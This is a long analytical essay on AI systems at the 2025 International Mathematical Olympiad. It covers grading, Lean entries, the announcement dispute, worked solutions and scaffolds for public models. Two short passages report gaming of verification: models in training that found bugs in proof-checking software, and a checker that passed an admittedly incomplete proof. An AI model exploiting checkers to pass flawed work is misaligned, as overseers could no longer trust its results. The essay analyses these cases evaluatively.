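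Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* points out that human scores would probably improve too if students could submit the best of several solutions. But an olympiad is unusual in forbidding this. A mathematician who needs a lemma proved does not care whether one copy of a model worked on it or fifty, as long as the proof is correct and affordable. More time, parallel work and automatic selection are available in real use, so for many purposes it is fair to count them as part of what the system can do. This argument doesn't cover everything on Tao's list. If the developers' experts picked out the good proof, a user would have to do that work instead. A user also sees all the failures that a company could leave out of its announcement.

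Selecting the best of many attempts also helps a weak model only up to a point. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts needs about 3,500 attempts to have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. Those attempts would yield, on average, three or four correct proofs and thousands of wrong ones. If a checker accepted just 1 percent of the wrong proofs, about 35 would pass, and a random choice from the accepted proofs would be right less than 10 percent of the time. Five correct proofs are therefore good evidence of a capable system even if the number of attempts is unknown, but much weaker evidence that the model itself was far better than a public one, because the public model might have done nearly as well with the same number of attempts and the same checker.

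### The entries with formal proofs

Harmonic and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also attempted the 2025 problems, and both wrote their proofs in Lean. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, solved five of the six. ByteDance reported that its system, Seed-Prover, fully solved four problems and partly solved a fifth in three days. The IMO confirmed its score of 30 points, a silver-medal result. Seed-Prover completed the fifth problem after the deadline.

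Lean checks proofs mechanically, so a grader's leniency doesn't affect whether a proof passes. Myers wrote in Jiang's thread that marking such entries is easier as long as the only possible scores are 0 and 7 and the formal version of the problem is correct. Lean does not award partial credit, so people must have decided on the two points that ByteDance got beyond its four complete solutions.

People also have to check the formal problem statement. Problem 3, for example, asked for the smallest constant for which a certain inequality always holds. A Lean theorem has to state a definite claim, and if a person writes the correct constant into it, the system only has to prove the answer, not find it. Buzzard noted that a company could also try several translations of a problem until its system made progress on one. He had emailed the organisers to suggest an official Lean translation and got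 no reply. Myers was also cautious because AI systems in training have found bugs in the software that checks their proofs.

Lean removes much of the doubt about whether a proof is correct, but it doesn't show how much computation the proof took or how many attempts failed. Three days is also far longer than the nine hours that students get for all six problems. The Lean entries are therefore no easier to compare with students' work than the prose entries are.

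### The dispute over the announcement date

*OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reports that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July before sharing their results. Samin wrote that the IMO and the cooperating companies had agreed on this date at their meeting on 16 July. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. *IMO 2025* complains that this was less than an hour after the students received their medals, and says they deserved the limelight to themselves for much longer.

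At the closing party, Myers discussed the announcement with Ria van Huffel, the IMO's secretary general. He reported, with her agreement, that the jury and coordinators generally found it rude and inappropriate to announce AI results so soon, though he was not speaking for the IMO or its board. The coordinators thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the same criticism less directly. In a post that Willison reproduced, he wrote that Google had not announced its results on the Friday because it respected the IMO board's original request. He said the board had asked all the companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. Luong told Axios that Google had waited for certification out of respect for the students (*Google and OpenAI are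 vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025).

Brown gave OpenAI's side. About two months earlier, he wrote, the IMO had emailed the company about taking part in a formal version of the contest, using Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language, and nobody approached it about a natural-language option. Before the announcement, OpenAI spoke to a member of the IMO board, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony. OpenAI published after the ceremony, at about 6 p.m. Australian time, and Brown said nobody had asked it to wait longer.

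These accounts are mostly compatible. If the IMO agreed on 28 July only with the companies at the meeting, OpenAI may not have known about the date, and Brown's board member may have mentioned only the ceremony. But OpenAI could have asked. Myers had written in June that companies wanting an independent assessment of natural-language proofs should have approached the organisers some time ago. Samin quoted someone involved who expected the IMO would have included OpenAI in the meeting if it had got in touch. OpenAI turned down the formal contest and apparently did not ask about any other arrangement, so it missed both the chance of official marking and the discussion about dates.

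OpenAI's early announcement also led Google to bring its own forward to 21 July, with the IMO's permission, while Harmonic kept to the agreed date. *IMO 2025* blames OpenAI's announcement for the scene with the laptops at the closing dinner. If that is right, the timing that was disputed as a matter of courtesy also made the checking worse, because coordinators were under pressure to give an opinion on the spot instead of having another week to read the proofs.

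The informatics olympiad's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (IOI, 2025) records a discussion of AI companies that had been invited, without the committee's involvement, to compete on site. One member described the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a cautionary tale. He said people there had mainly complained about the lack of transparency and advance notice, and had strongly wanted the attention to stay on the children. Only one AI company was due to take part on site at that year's informatics contest.

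## What the solved problems required

OpenAI's and Google's proofs of the first five problems were probably correct, but how impressive that is depends on how hard the problems were. In his preview of the contest for Epoch AI, Burnham explained what he would look for. Every olympiad problem takes care and background knowledge, he wrote, and the hard ones also need abstraction (deriving general truths about the objects in the problem), creativity (coming up with something new) and depth (a long chain of steps). After reading the problems and the AI proofs, he concluded in an August 2025 analysis for Epoch AI that the five solved problems had needed no abilities that existing models hadn't already shown.

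### A paper with a gap in the middle

Burnham's argument starts with difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the coach who helped mark Problem 3. The scale in Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) runs from 0 to 60 in steps of 5, though few problems get more than 50. The table gives the 2025 ratings and Burnham's view of what each problem requires of a human.

| Problem | Field | MOHS rating | What it takes |
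|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | A single insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Doing the obvious thing |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | A fair amount of case-by-case analysis |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Doing the obvious thing |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long solution |

The 2025 paper had one exceptionally hard problem instead of the usual two hard ones. That problem was rated 50, a rating only two others have received since 2000. Five problems were rated 25 or below, which has happened in only one other paper in that period.

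Suppose a system can solve every problem up to some rating and none above it. Systems with limits of 25, 35 and 45 would all have scored 35 points in 2025, although the last is far better than the first. That score would show only that a system's limit was at least 25, and AI had already passed that level. In May, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the USAMO, a US national contest with the same format as the IMO. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The new models could match AlphaProof's best result only by solving a problem much harder than any that AI had solved before.

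The human results fit the ratings. vEnhance says that essentially everyone ranked from 9th to 90th solved five problems. He wrote a full solution to Problem 3 within an hour, whereas he normally feels lucky to solve a Problem 3 or 6 in 4.5 hours. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Davis and Marcus, 2025) reports that only six of the 630 contestants got full marks on Problem 6, and another 55 got between one and five points.

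Chen warns that the ratings are subjective, and he has had second thoughts about publishing them. In *MOHS was a mistake* (vEnhance, 2024), he wrote that his students could not think clearly when they argued about difficulty, and that he had meant the scale partly as a pun and partly to help beginners find practice problems. A scale made for teenagers may also be a poor guide to what is hard for a machine. For example, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover Announcement* reports that Seed-Prover earned full marks on Problems 2 to 5 but only two points on Problem 1, which is rated 5. No public model solved Problem 1 either.

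### Problem 1: covering a triangle with lines

The points (a, b), where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1, form a triangle with n points along each side. Exactly n different lines must together cover all of these points. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. For each n from 3 upwards, contestants had to find how many of the n lines can be sunny.

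The solution in Chen's *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (2025) depends on counting the points on the edge of the triangle. Each side has n points and the three corners belong to two sides each, so there are 3n − 3 edge points. A line along a side covers n of them, but any other line crosses the edge at most twice, so it covers at most two. If none of the n lines ran along a side, they would cover at most 2n edge points, which is less than 3n − 3 whenever n is more than 3. At least one line must therefore run along a side when n is more than 3.

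Removing that side along with its points leaves a triangle with n − 1 points along each side, covered by n − 1 lines. The removed line wasn't sunny, so the number of sunny lines is unchanged. Repeating this brings every case down to n = 3, where three lines cover six points.

If one of those three lines is a side, three points remain for the other two lines. One of these lines must cover two of the points, and any two lie on a line parallel to a side, so only the other line can be sunny and the count is 0 or 1. If none of the three lines is a side, each must cover exactly two points. A corner shares a side with every other point except the midpoint of the opposite side, so each line must join a corner to the opposite midpoint, and all three are sunny. Adding sides back gives the same counts for any larger n, so the answer is 0, 1 or 3.

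Most people can see from a drawing that cutting off a side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, and Chen covers the reduction in one sentence. Burnham found that Google's system needed paragraphs of algebra for it, and that OpenAI's proof was logically similar. He thought the models lacked anything like human spatial intuition and needed extra thinking time to find an algebraic argument instead.

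The proof in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) differs from Chen's in more than notation, because it removes all the lines that aren't sunny at once. Suppose v of the n lines are vertical. The column of points at x = a contains n + 1 − a points, and a line that isn't vertical can cover only one of them. If no vertical line covers that column, the other n − v lines must cover it, which is impossible when a ≤ v. The vertical lines must therefore cover the first v columns. The same argument works in the other two directions.

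If there are k sunny lines, removing the other lines and the points they cover leaves a triangle with k points per side that the sunny lines must cover by themselves. Google's proof then uses the same edge count as Chen's to show that 3k − 3 can't be more than 2k, so k is at most 3. The case k = 2 fails because each sunny line covers at most one of the three remaining points. Much of the algebra only shows that the leftover points form a triangle after a shift of coordinates.

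Other readers liked this approach more than Burnham did. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* called OpenAI's solution very human, and Google's less intuitive but much neater. The commenter was a little suspicious that an equivalent problem might have been in Google's training data, but would be even more impressed if it wasn't. Another doubted that Google's proof was neater overall but admired the lemma, which makes it easy to rule out two sunny lines. These comments don't fit well with Burnham's view that the two proofs were alike, but they suggest that Google's algebra contained a good idea, even if the model found it because it couldn't rely on a picture.

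### Problem 3: substitutions that keep working

Problem 3 is about functions f that take positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers. A function is "bonza" if f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for every a and b. Contestants had to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is at most cn for every bonza function and every n. The answer is 4, and Chen's route to it consists almost entirely of choosing values for a and b:

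1. Set both equal to n. Then f(n) divides n^n − f(n)^f(n). It also divides the second term, so it must divide n^n. In particular, if p is prime, f(p) is a power of p, possibly 1.
2. Suppose f(q) is more than 1 for some prime q. Set a = q and b = n. By Fermat's little theorem, n^q leaves the same remainder as n on division by q, and it follows that q divides n − f(n). If infinitely many primes q behave like this, n − f(n) must be zero, so f(n) = n for every n. Every other bonza function has f(q) = 1 for all large primes q.
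3. For these other functions, take any odd prime p. Choose a large prime q that does not leave remainder 1 on division by p, and set a = p and b = q. Then f(p) divides q^p − 1, which p does not divide, so f(p) = 1.
4. If an odd prime p divided f(n), it would also divide n. But setting a = n and b = p shows that p would divide p^n − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) is a power of 2.
5. Set a = n and b = 5. Then f(n) divides 5^n − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 5^n − 1 is four times the largest that divides n, so f(n) is at most 4n.

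One example then shows that no smaller constant works. Let f(n) be 1 when n is odd, 16 when n is 4, and 2 when n is any other even number. This function is bonza, and f(4) is four times 4.

A solver can start by substituting numbers, without a clever construction, because the condition holds for every pair and each substitution gives a new fact. Prime numbers are natural choices in a question about divisibility, and they also give the strongest facts. Burnham quotes a mathematics YouTuber who said that simply investigating this problem leads to the solution. Language models had been good at this kind of work for some time.

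Both companies' proofs follow roughly this path, and Google's ends with the same example as Chen's. In the finite case of step 2, Chen uses Dirichlet's theorem, an advanced result about primes and remainders, to find a suitable large prime. Google's proof instead multiplies together all the primes p for which f(p) is more than 1. If their product M is finite and greater than 2, every other prime must leave remainder 1 on division by M. But M − 1 has a prime factor, which is not one of the multiplied primes and is too small to leave that remainder. So 2 is the only prime p for which f(p) can be more than 1. The argument is neat and more elementary than Chen's, but a strong student would recognise the trick from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

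Problems 4 and 5 are also straightforward for a trained contestant. In Problem 4, each term of an infinite sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before. Starting from 72, the next term is 36 + 24 + 18 = 78, and the sequence then stays at 78. Every term must be a multiple of 6, since otherwise the sequence would keep shrinking, and the rest of the solution works through a few cases. Problem 5 is a two-player game in which each player has a simple strategy. One plays zero until they can win with a single large number, and the other always plays the largest number allowed.

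### Problem 6: the one they missed

In Problem 6, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid of squares, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square.

The obvious approach is to leave the diagonal uncovered. Each row then needs a strip on each side of the gap, except the first and last rows, which need only one strip. That makes 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4048 tiles. This is the minimum when the gaps are on the diagonal, because any rectangle containing two of the squares next to the diagonal would also cover a gap.

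A better solution has to move the gaps. In a 4 by 4 grid, the diagonal needs six tiles, but this arrangement needs five, with letters for tiles and dots for gaps:

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

The same pinwheel pattern works on the large grid because 2025 is 45 squared. It uses 44 × 44 = 1936 square tiles in the interior and 176 narrower tiles around the border, for a total of 2112.

A contestant then has to prove that no other arrangement does better, and there are far too many to check. Listing the column of the gap in each row gives 2025 different numbers. By the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, any such list contains a rising or falling sequence of at least 45 numbers, not necessarily neighbours. Every arrangement therefore has a long run of gaps that moves steadily right or steadily left down the grid. Such runs force extra tiles, and the diagonal is the worst example. The contestant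 still has to turn the runs into an exact count, usually by finding enough squares that no two of them can share a tile.

The problem doesn't mention lists or rising sequences, so the solver has to think of them. Even so, *Notes on IMO 2025* (2026) reports that its author, who has never competed in a mathematics olympiad, solved it along with Problems 1 and 4, but not the other three. *Formalization of IMO 2025 P6 (the Matilda problem)* (lean-tom, 2026) reports a complete Lean proof of about 4,700 lines. The length alone isn't good evidence of difficulty, since ByteDance's system wrote 4,000 lines for the much easier Problem 4.

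Burnham concluded from the lack of any partial credit that no language model had found even the number 2112. That inference is reasonable but not certain for unreleased systems that submitted nothing. Wei told Sequoia Capital that he doubted he could have solved the problem himself, even with months to think and a big hint about the main idea. He said models were better at problems made up of many small steps than at combinatorics, which often needs a leap of insight. This fits Burnham's description, in which OpenAI's model solved the problems that reward steady work but failed the one that needed an unexpected idea.

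### How the proofs were written

Google's proofs are tidy mathematical prose with headings, lemmas and full sentences, while OpenAI's are written in fragments. In part of the Problem 3 proof that Burnham quotes, OpenAI's model writes "So cannot. So indeed:" after reaching a contradiction. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both of New York University, compared OpenAI's style to an informal talk by a mathematician who isn't good at giving them and keeps muttering reassurances.

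They also thought OpenAI's proofs of Problems 1, 2 and 4 were correct but significantly worse as mathematics. The biggest difference was in Problem 2, a geometry problem about two intersecting circles. OpenAI's model turned the whole problem into algebra and wrote more than 300 lines of calculation. Burnham had predicted in his preview that language models would handle geometry this way.

Google's proof mixes geometric insight with calculation. It begins with classical facts about angle bisectors, then introduces an extra point that completes a parallelogram. This is the point where the line touches the circle, and Chen's solution uses it too. The proof then finds lengths with cosines and sets up coordinates to check which side of a line two points are on. Davis and Marcus's description of it as the Euclid-style answer that the problem's authors must have had in mind is therefore only partly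 true, but the proof is still much closer to a human solution than Burnham had expected.

Davis and Marcus took the style of OpenAI's proofs as strong evidence that its system was not simply a standard language model, and so doubted that it would be useful in as many fields as one. A more ordinary explanation is that training that rewards correct proofs, but not pleasant prose, doesn't push a model to write full sentences. Companies normally add training that makes answers readable. Wei, who called the style "a little atrocious", said the small team hadn't put as much effort into this, although OpenAI knew how. Brown said the team had considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs before publishing them but chose to post the originals for transparency.

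Burnham thought the text looked more like a model's private reasoning than a finished answer, but suspected this didn't matter much because the logic was perfectly human. The comparison with Google supports him, since both systems solved the same five problems, one in polished prose and the other in fragments. The style therefore seems to depend on the last stages of training rather than on how well the model reasons.

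The style may still have been useful. In Asher's thread, Meiburg worried that readers might for a while have to choose between elegant proofs with hidden gaps and awkward ones that spell everything out. A grader can find mistakes more easily in the awkward kind. If OpenAI trained its model against a grader that penalised missing steps, blunt and explicit proofs would be roughly the expected result. This is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't described its grader.

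### Reliability or a new ability

Burnham thought the real achievement was reliability. The companies could submit only one proof per problem, and each submitted five proofs without a logical gap. He believed earlier models could already solve problems of this kind, but the new systems did so more consistently.

Three of the five solved problems can be done by working through the obvious steps, and a fourth by a long calculation. The small inventions in Google's solutions to Problems 1 and 3 are well within reach of a good olympiad student. Nothing in the proofs resembles the change of viewpoint that Problem 6 needs.

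His conclusion is weakest on Problem 1. A model that sometimes solves a problem can become more reliable at it, but no public model had solved this one. Burnham's explanation was that the experimental models just had more time to find the algebra. He may be right, but the published proofs don't show whether the models only needed longer or had learned something new.

He had also expected less before the contest. In his preview, he thought a language model was very unlikely to solve Problem 3 or 6, but said that doing so would be a leap forward in proof-writing, if only because the proofs would be long. Problem 3 turned out to be easy for its position, so he was right to give less credit for it. But soon after OpenAI's announcement, he wrote that language models had improved at proofs sooner than he expected. By his own account, then, there was real progress in July, even if the contest couldn't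 show how much.

Many people who worked on AI and mathematics considered this progress the main result. Wei said that improvement on tasks that are hard to verify had excited the team from the start. Jason Rute, who works on AI for formal proofs, wrote in Asher's thread that this improvement was the major selling point of OpenAI's work. A model that writes proofs in ordinary prose has to check whether each step follows, without Lean to reject the bad ones.

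Small improvements in that judgement make a big difference in long proofs. Suppose a single wrong step ruins a proof. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a 20-step proof in 36 percent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete it in 82 percent. For a 100-step proof, the rates are 0.6 percent and 37 percent. Real models can go back and correct mistakes, so the actual numbers are less extreme, but reliability still limits how long an argument a model can complete. It therefore seems wrong to treat reliability as separate from reasoning ability.

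But a reliable model can still lack the idea a problem requires. Even one that makes no mistakes will fail Problem 6 if it doesn't come up with rising and falling sequences. It is also unclear how far the improvement extends beyond mathematics. Proofs are among the milder examples of tasks that are hard to verify. Burnham considered them a sweet spot because a computer can't check the prose but people have well-developed standards for judging it. Davis and Marcus saw little reason to assume that undisclosed methods would carry over to other kinds of problem.

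The improvement could still affect how long the companies' lead lasted. In a comment on Halberstadt's *GDM also claims IMO gold medal* (2025), Vladimir Nesov called the details of Google's result even more surprising than those of OpenAI's. He argued that once a system can write good proofs automatically, even slowly and expensively, its proofs can be used as training data, and ordinary models might learn from them within a few months what a proof is.

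## How public models did on the same problems

Burnham argued that the July systems were mainly more reliable than earlier ones. If so, public models should have solved some of the same problems some of the time, and more attempts with better checking should have brought them closer to 35 points. Two groups of academics tested public models on the 2025 problems within days of the contest. Using the same Google model, one group got a score below bronze and the other reported a gold-medal score.

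### The MathArena test

MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, runs models on new mathematics contests as soon as the problems appear. The paper *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's results for six models on the 2025 olympiad. Five were public before the contest, and the team added the sixth, GPT-5, when it came out in August.

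For each answer, a model wrote 32 proofs and compared them two at a time, as in a knockout tournament, submitting the winner after five rounds. Each model did this four times per problem, so its 24 graded answers were chosen from 768 drafts. The graders had to write their own marking schemes. Two people marked each answer independently, without knowing which model had written it.

The table gives the average points over the four runs and the cost of one run through all six problems. Some totals differ slightly from the sum of the problem scores because of rounding.

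| | GPT-5 (August) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | o4-mini | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Problem 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Problem 3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Problem 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Problem 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Problem 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
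| Total (of 42) | 16.0 | 13.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Cost | $54 | $108 | $56 | $26 | $132 | $15 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models released before the contest, earning just under 32 percent of the points. It finished 5.7 points short of bronze and 21.7 short of gold. GPT-5 was still 3 points short of bronze.

Selection raised these scores considerably. One grader looked through some of the original drafts, found many very weak, and estimated that the models would have scored below 10 percent, or about 4 points, without the knockout. Some rejected drafts seemed more coherent than the winners but contained more factual errors, so the models chose fairly sensibly.

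Writing for Epoch AI, Burnham took the MathArena result as a sign that ordinary test-time scaling gets "much of the way to gold". This is generous in terms of points, since selection raised Gemini's score from perhaps 4 to 13, still 22 short of gold. The results on individual problems support him better. In the best of its four runs, Gemini solved Problem 3 and got substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5, where the MathArena team thought the remaining mistakes were fairly minor.

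Gemini lost 21.7 points, 13 of them on Problems 1 and 2. None of the five older models averaged more than 1.1 points on either problem. Gemini sometimes succeeded on Problems 3 to 5 but needed to do so more consistently. Choosing among 32 drafts helps with consistency, but only if at least one draft contains the proof.

Grok 4 often gave a final answer with almost no explanation, which earns few points at an olympiad. When Gemini couldn't find a proof, it sometimes cited theorems that don't exist.

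### Huang and Yang's loop

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, tried a different scaffold. They had noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always ran out of thinking space on olympiad problems. It could use at most 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before answering, and even a trivial fact could take a few thousand. A new draft starts again from nothing with the same limit, so 32 drafts may all stop too early. Their program instead kept working on one proof over many calls to the model:

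1. The model drafts a solution. The instructions stress rigour and tell it to present only partial results if it can't finish.
2. It reviews and improves the draft, with another 32,768 tokens to think.
3. A fresh call, with instructions to act as a strict grader, goes through the proof step by step and lists the problems. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps in justification. It must not try to fix anything.
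4. Optionally, the model reviews this list and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model corrects the proof, and the program returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a proof that passes the check five times, and gives up on one that keeps having serious errors.

Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly until it produced an accepted proof. They used no web search, code or other tools. They reported correct solutions to Problems 1 to 5, the same five that the companies' systems had solved.

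On Problem 6, Gemini gave the obvious but wrong answer of 4048, while OpenAI's model gave no answer. Gemini's attempted proof that 4048 is the minimum assumes that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile that spans several rows can be to the left of one uncovered square and to the right of another.

The result in the first two versions of the paper was less impressive than the headline, because Gemini had received hints to use induction on Problem 1 and coordinates on Problem 2. Huang and Yang argued that a bigger system would try these standard methods anyway, so the hints only saved computation. That is partly reasonable, but someone who knows a solution can pick the right method from the list of standard ones. The public models in MathArena's test had also done worst on these two problems. Without the points from them, the loop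 would have scored 21, enough for bronze but well short of silver.

The third version, dated 31 July, added solutions to both problems without hints, which took more sampling. This largely answers the objection. But by then Huang and Yang knew the method could reach a proof, which an entrant in a real contest would not have known, and this gave them a good reason to keep running it.

A later version, retitled *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, reports that the loop also solved five problems with either Grok 4 or GPT-5. The paper compares these results with best-of-32 scores. Grok 4's gain is large whether its best-of-32 score is 21.4 percent, as the paper reports, or 12 percent, as in the table above.

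No official graders marked the proofs. Huang and Yang printed them in full as evidence, and Burnham noted in August that the result was neither preregistered nor independently verified. Preregistration would have meant publishing the program, the number of runs and the stopping rule before the contest. Readers can check the five proofs, but without preregistration they can't tell how many other set-ups failed first.

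At least one of the proofs of Problem 1 is correct, though roundabout. In it, Gemini starts as Chen's solution does, by removing lines along the sides. Chen then counts points on the edge, while Gemini labels each line by the points where it meets the three sides and uses half a page of algebra to show that for four or more lines, one label would have to be out of range.

MathArena also ran one outside test on new problems, using the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students. The later version of the paper gives the score as 94.5 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for the model alone.

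### The loop on harder problems

Luong and colleagues at Google got a much smaller improvement when they ran the published program with Gemini 2.5 Pro on their 30 hard proof problems. They allowed up to 30 rounds of checking and repair per run and up to 100 parallel runs per problem, but the score from their expert graders rose only from 17.6 to 24.8 percent. The program had accepted a proof for 28 of the 30 problems, so most of the proofs it accepted were flawed.

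Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, found one way this can happen. In their own run of the loop, the program accepted a proof that came with a note explaining that it was incomplete and which final step was missing. The same text passed 6 of 20 further checks, but it never passed when they deleted the note. Apparently, when the note was there, the checker verified the partial results and passed the proof even though they didn't solve the problem. The drafting instructions to give honest partial results probably made this more likely.

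Running the loop many times makes it more likely that a proof with such a mistake is accepted. A proof that passes 30 percent of checks will pass five in a row only 0.24 percent of the time. But if 100 parallel runs each produce a proof like this, the chance that at least one passes all five is about 22 percent, and the program stops once it has an accepted proof.

The gain is also larger on easier problems. On 30 easier proof problems, Luong and colleagues found that the loop raised Gemini's score from 55.2 to 69.5 percent, twice the improvement on the hard ones. A loop of checks and repairs works best on a proof that is nearly right, and the first five problems of the 2025 olympiad suited it because they were easy to medium in difficulty. Huang and Yang's result is therefore believable, even though the same program did badly on Google's problems. However, it probably overstates how well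 the program would do on a harder exam.

### Problems the models may have seen

Both tests in the 2025 paper used new problems. This was an advantage because a model that has seen a test's problems or solutions in its training data (contamination) can repeat a proof it could not have found itself.

Balunović and colleagues measured the effect by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. One exam may be harder than the other, so they used human results to adjust for difficulty. A model that matches a certain percentile of contestants on one exam should match roughly the same percentile on the other. Most models did 10 to 20 percentage points better on the 2024 exam than expected, and one did nearly 60 points better. The difference was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest.

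MathArena ran its tests between a few hours and a few days after each contest, too soon for a company to have trained a model on the solutions. GPT-5 could have been trained on them, because OpenAI released it three weeks after people had posted solutions online. But it scored zero on Problem 2 and 2.3 points on Problem 1, so it had probably not memorised the solutions.

Researchers can also pass on what they know about a contest to a model that has never seen the problems. Someone who has read the solutions may adjust the instructions until the program finds them. The hints to Gemini were an open example. Huang and Yang say they started using their checker well before the olympiad, which makes hidden adjustments less of a worry.

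Scores on the 2025 problems become weaker evidence with every new model, because more of the training data dates from after the contest. Expert grades collected by Luong and colleagues suggest how large the distortion can be. Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that runs several copies at once, scored 76.2 percent on the 2025 USAMO, which was held months before the model's release, but 11.1 percent on 18 new problems written by medallists. With Huang and Yang's loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.4 percent on the USAMO and 17.5 percent on the new problems. The new problems may have been harder, but that probably explains only part of the difference, because Google's olympiad system scored 69.0 percent on the USAMO and 61.1 percent on the new problems.

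Rewriting old problems only partly corrects for memorization, because a model that has memorized the method can still use it after the numbers change. Luong and colleagues changed names, numbers and wording in their 400 short-answer problems, and the five models they compared scored 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points lower on the changed versions.

Google's hard proof problems have been public since November 2025, so they now have the same weakness. Dang and colleagues report 87.6 percent using Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, with their own scaffold, well above the olympiad system's 65.7 percent. It is unclear how much publication of the problems helped. Claude Opus 4.6, another 2026 model, scored only 23.8 percent in single attempts and 85.7 percent with the scaffold. If it had memorised the solutions, it should have done better without the scaffold.

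### How much of the lead was training

The best way to separate the effect of training from the effects of scaffold and computation would be to run the internal and public models with the same scaffold and budget, but nobody outside the companies could do this. The closest substitute is the set of 30 hard proof problems on which researchers have tested both Gemini 2.5 Pro, in several set-ups, and Google's olympiad system. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the bare model and the olympiad system each set-up closes.

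| System | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 17.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's loop | 24.8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a plain loop and a large budget | 34.3% | 35% |
| Public Deep Think | 37.6% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Dang and colleagues' scaffold | 55% | 78% |
| Google's olympiad system | 65.7% | 100% |

The scaffold from Dang and colleagues closes most of the gap without changing the model. When a proof stalls, it prompts the model to list the unproved claims that the proof depends on. It then gives each claim and its opposite to fresh copies of the model, without the failed proof. If a copy proves the opposite of a claim, the scaffold rules out that approach.

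Withholding the failed proof seems to help. In an experiment with 73 such claims, the smaller Gemini 3 Flash settled 30 when given only the claim and 25 when also given the earlier attempts. It failed on 20 of the original 30 when those attempts were included. Some of this effect may come from the longer text rather than the bad arguments in it.

The plain loop in the table is the same scaffold without this step, with as much computation on each problem as the full version used on its hardest one. So roughly 17 of the 37 points gained came from computation and an ordinary loop of solving and checking, and 21 came from a cleverer scaffold. The full version cost about $41 per problem, compared with the $372 that Dang and colleagues estimate for Huang and Yang's loop.

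Deep Think allows a separate estimate of how much training contributed to Google's 48-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on these problems. If Tay is right that the public version was basically the olympiad model with its settings turned down, training explains none of the 28 points between those two, and therefore at most 20 of the 48. An estimate based on Dang and colleagues' scaffold leaves about 11 points for training. Training would then account for between a fifth and two fifths of the lead, and scaffold and computation for the rest.

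Two public models released in late 2025 also trailed the July system, scoring about half as much despite months of further work on training. A table in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a small open-weight model from Nvidia, gives expert grades of 30.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 35.7 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Nvidia model went from 40.7 to 53.4 percent over five rounds of checking and revision, but those grades came from a model rather than human experts.

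For the olympiad problems, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether Huang and Yang's result is sound. If it is, a public model with a good enough scaffold could score 35 points, and the companies didn't need better training to get that score. All six problems would have cost about $2,200, at $372 each. If we count only MathArena's independently graded scores, about 22 of the 35 points remain unexplained.

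These percentages are imprecise because they are calculated as if the effects of training, scaffold and computation added up, but a better-trained model may get more out of the same scaffold. The olympiad system might score well above 65.7 percent with Dang and colleagues' program, which would make the remaining gap larger than 11 points. The grading also differs, since experts marked the bare model, Deep Think and the olympiad system, while the figures for the newer scaffold come mainly from an automatic grader. Human graders did give the scaffold's proofs similar marks.

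The amount of computation the companies used is unknown, so it is especially uncertain how much of their advantage came from computation and how much from the scaffold. Google could have spent $50 on each problem or $50,000. If it spent $50, its system was far more efficient than the public alternatives, probably because of better training. If it spent $50,000, a customer might have gained much of the same advantage by spending more on public models.

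Six problems is also a very small sample. If a model completely solves a problem in half of its attempts, its average over four runs will typically be off by 1.75 points. Over three such problems, the total score will typically be off by about 3 points, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in MathArena's test. The companies each published a single result, while MathArena averaged four.

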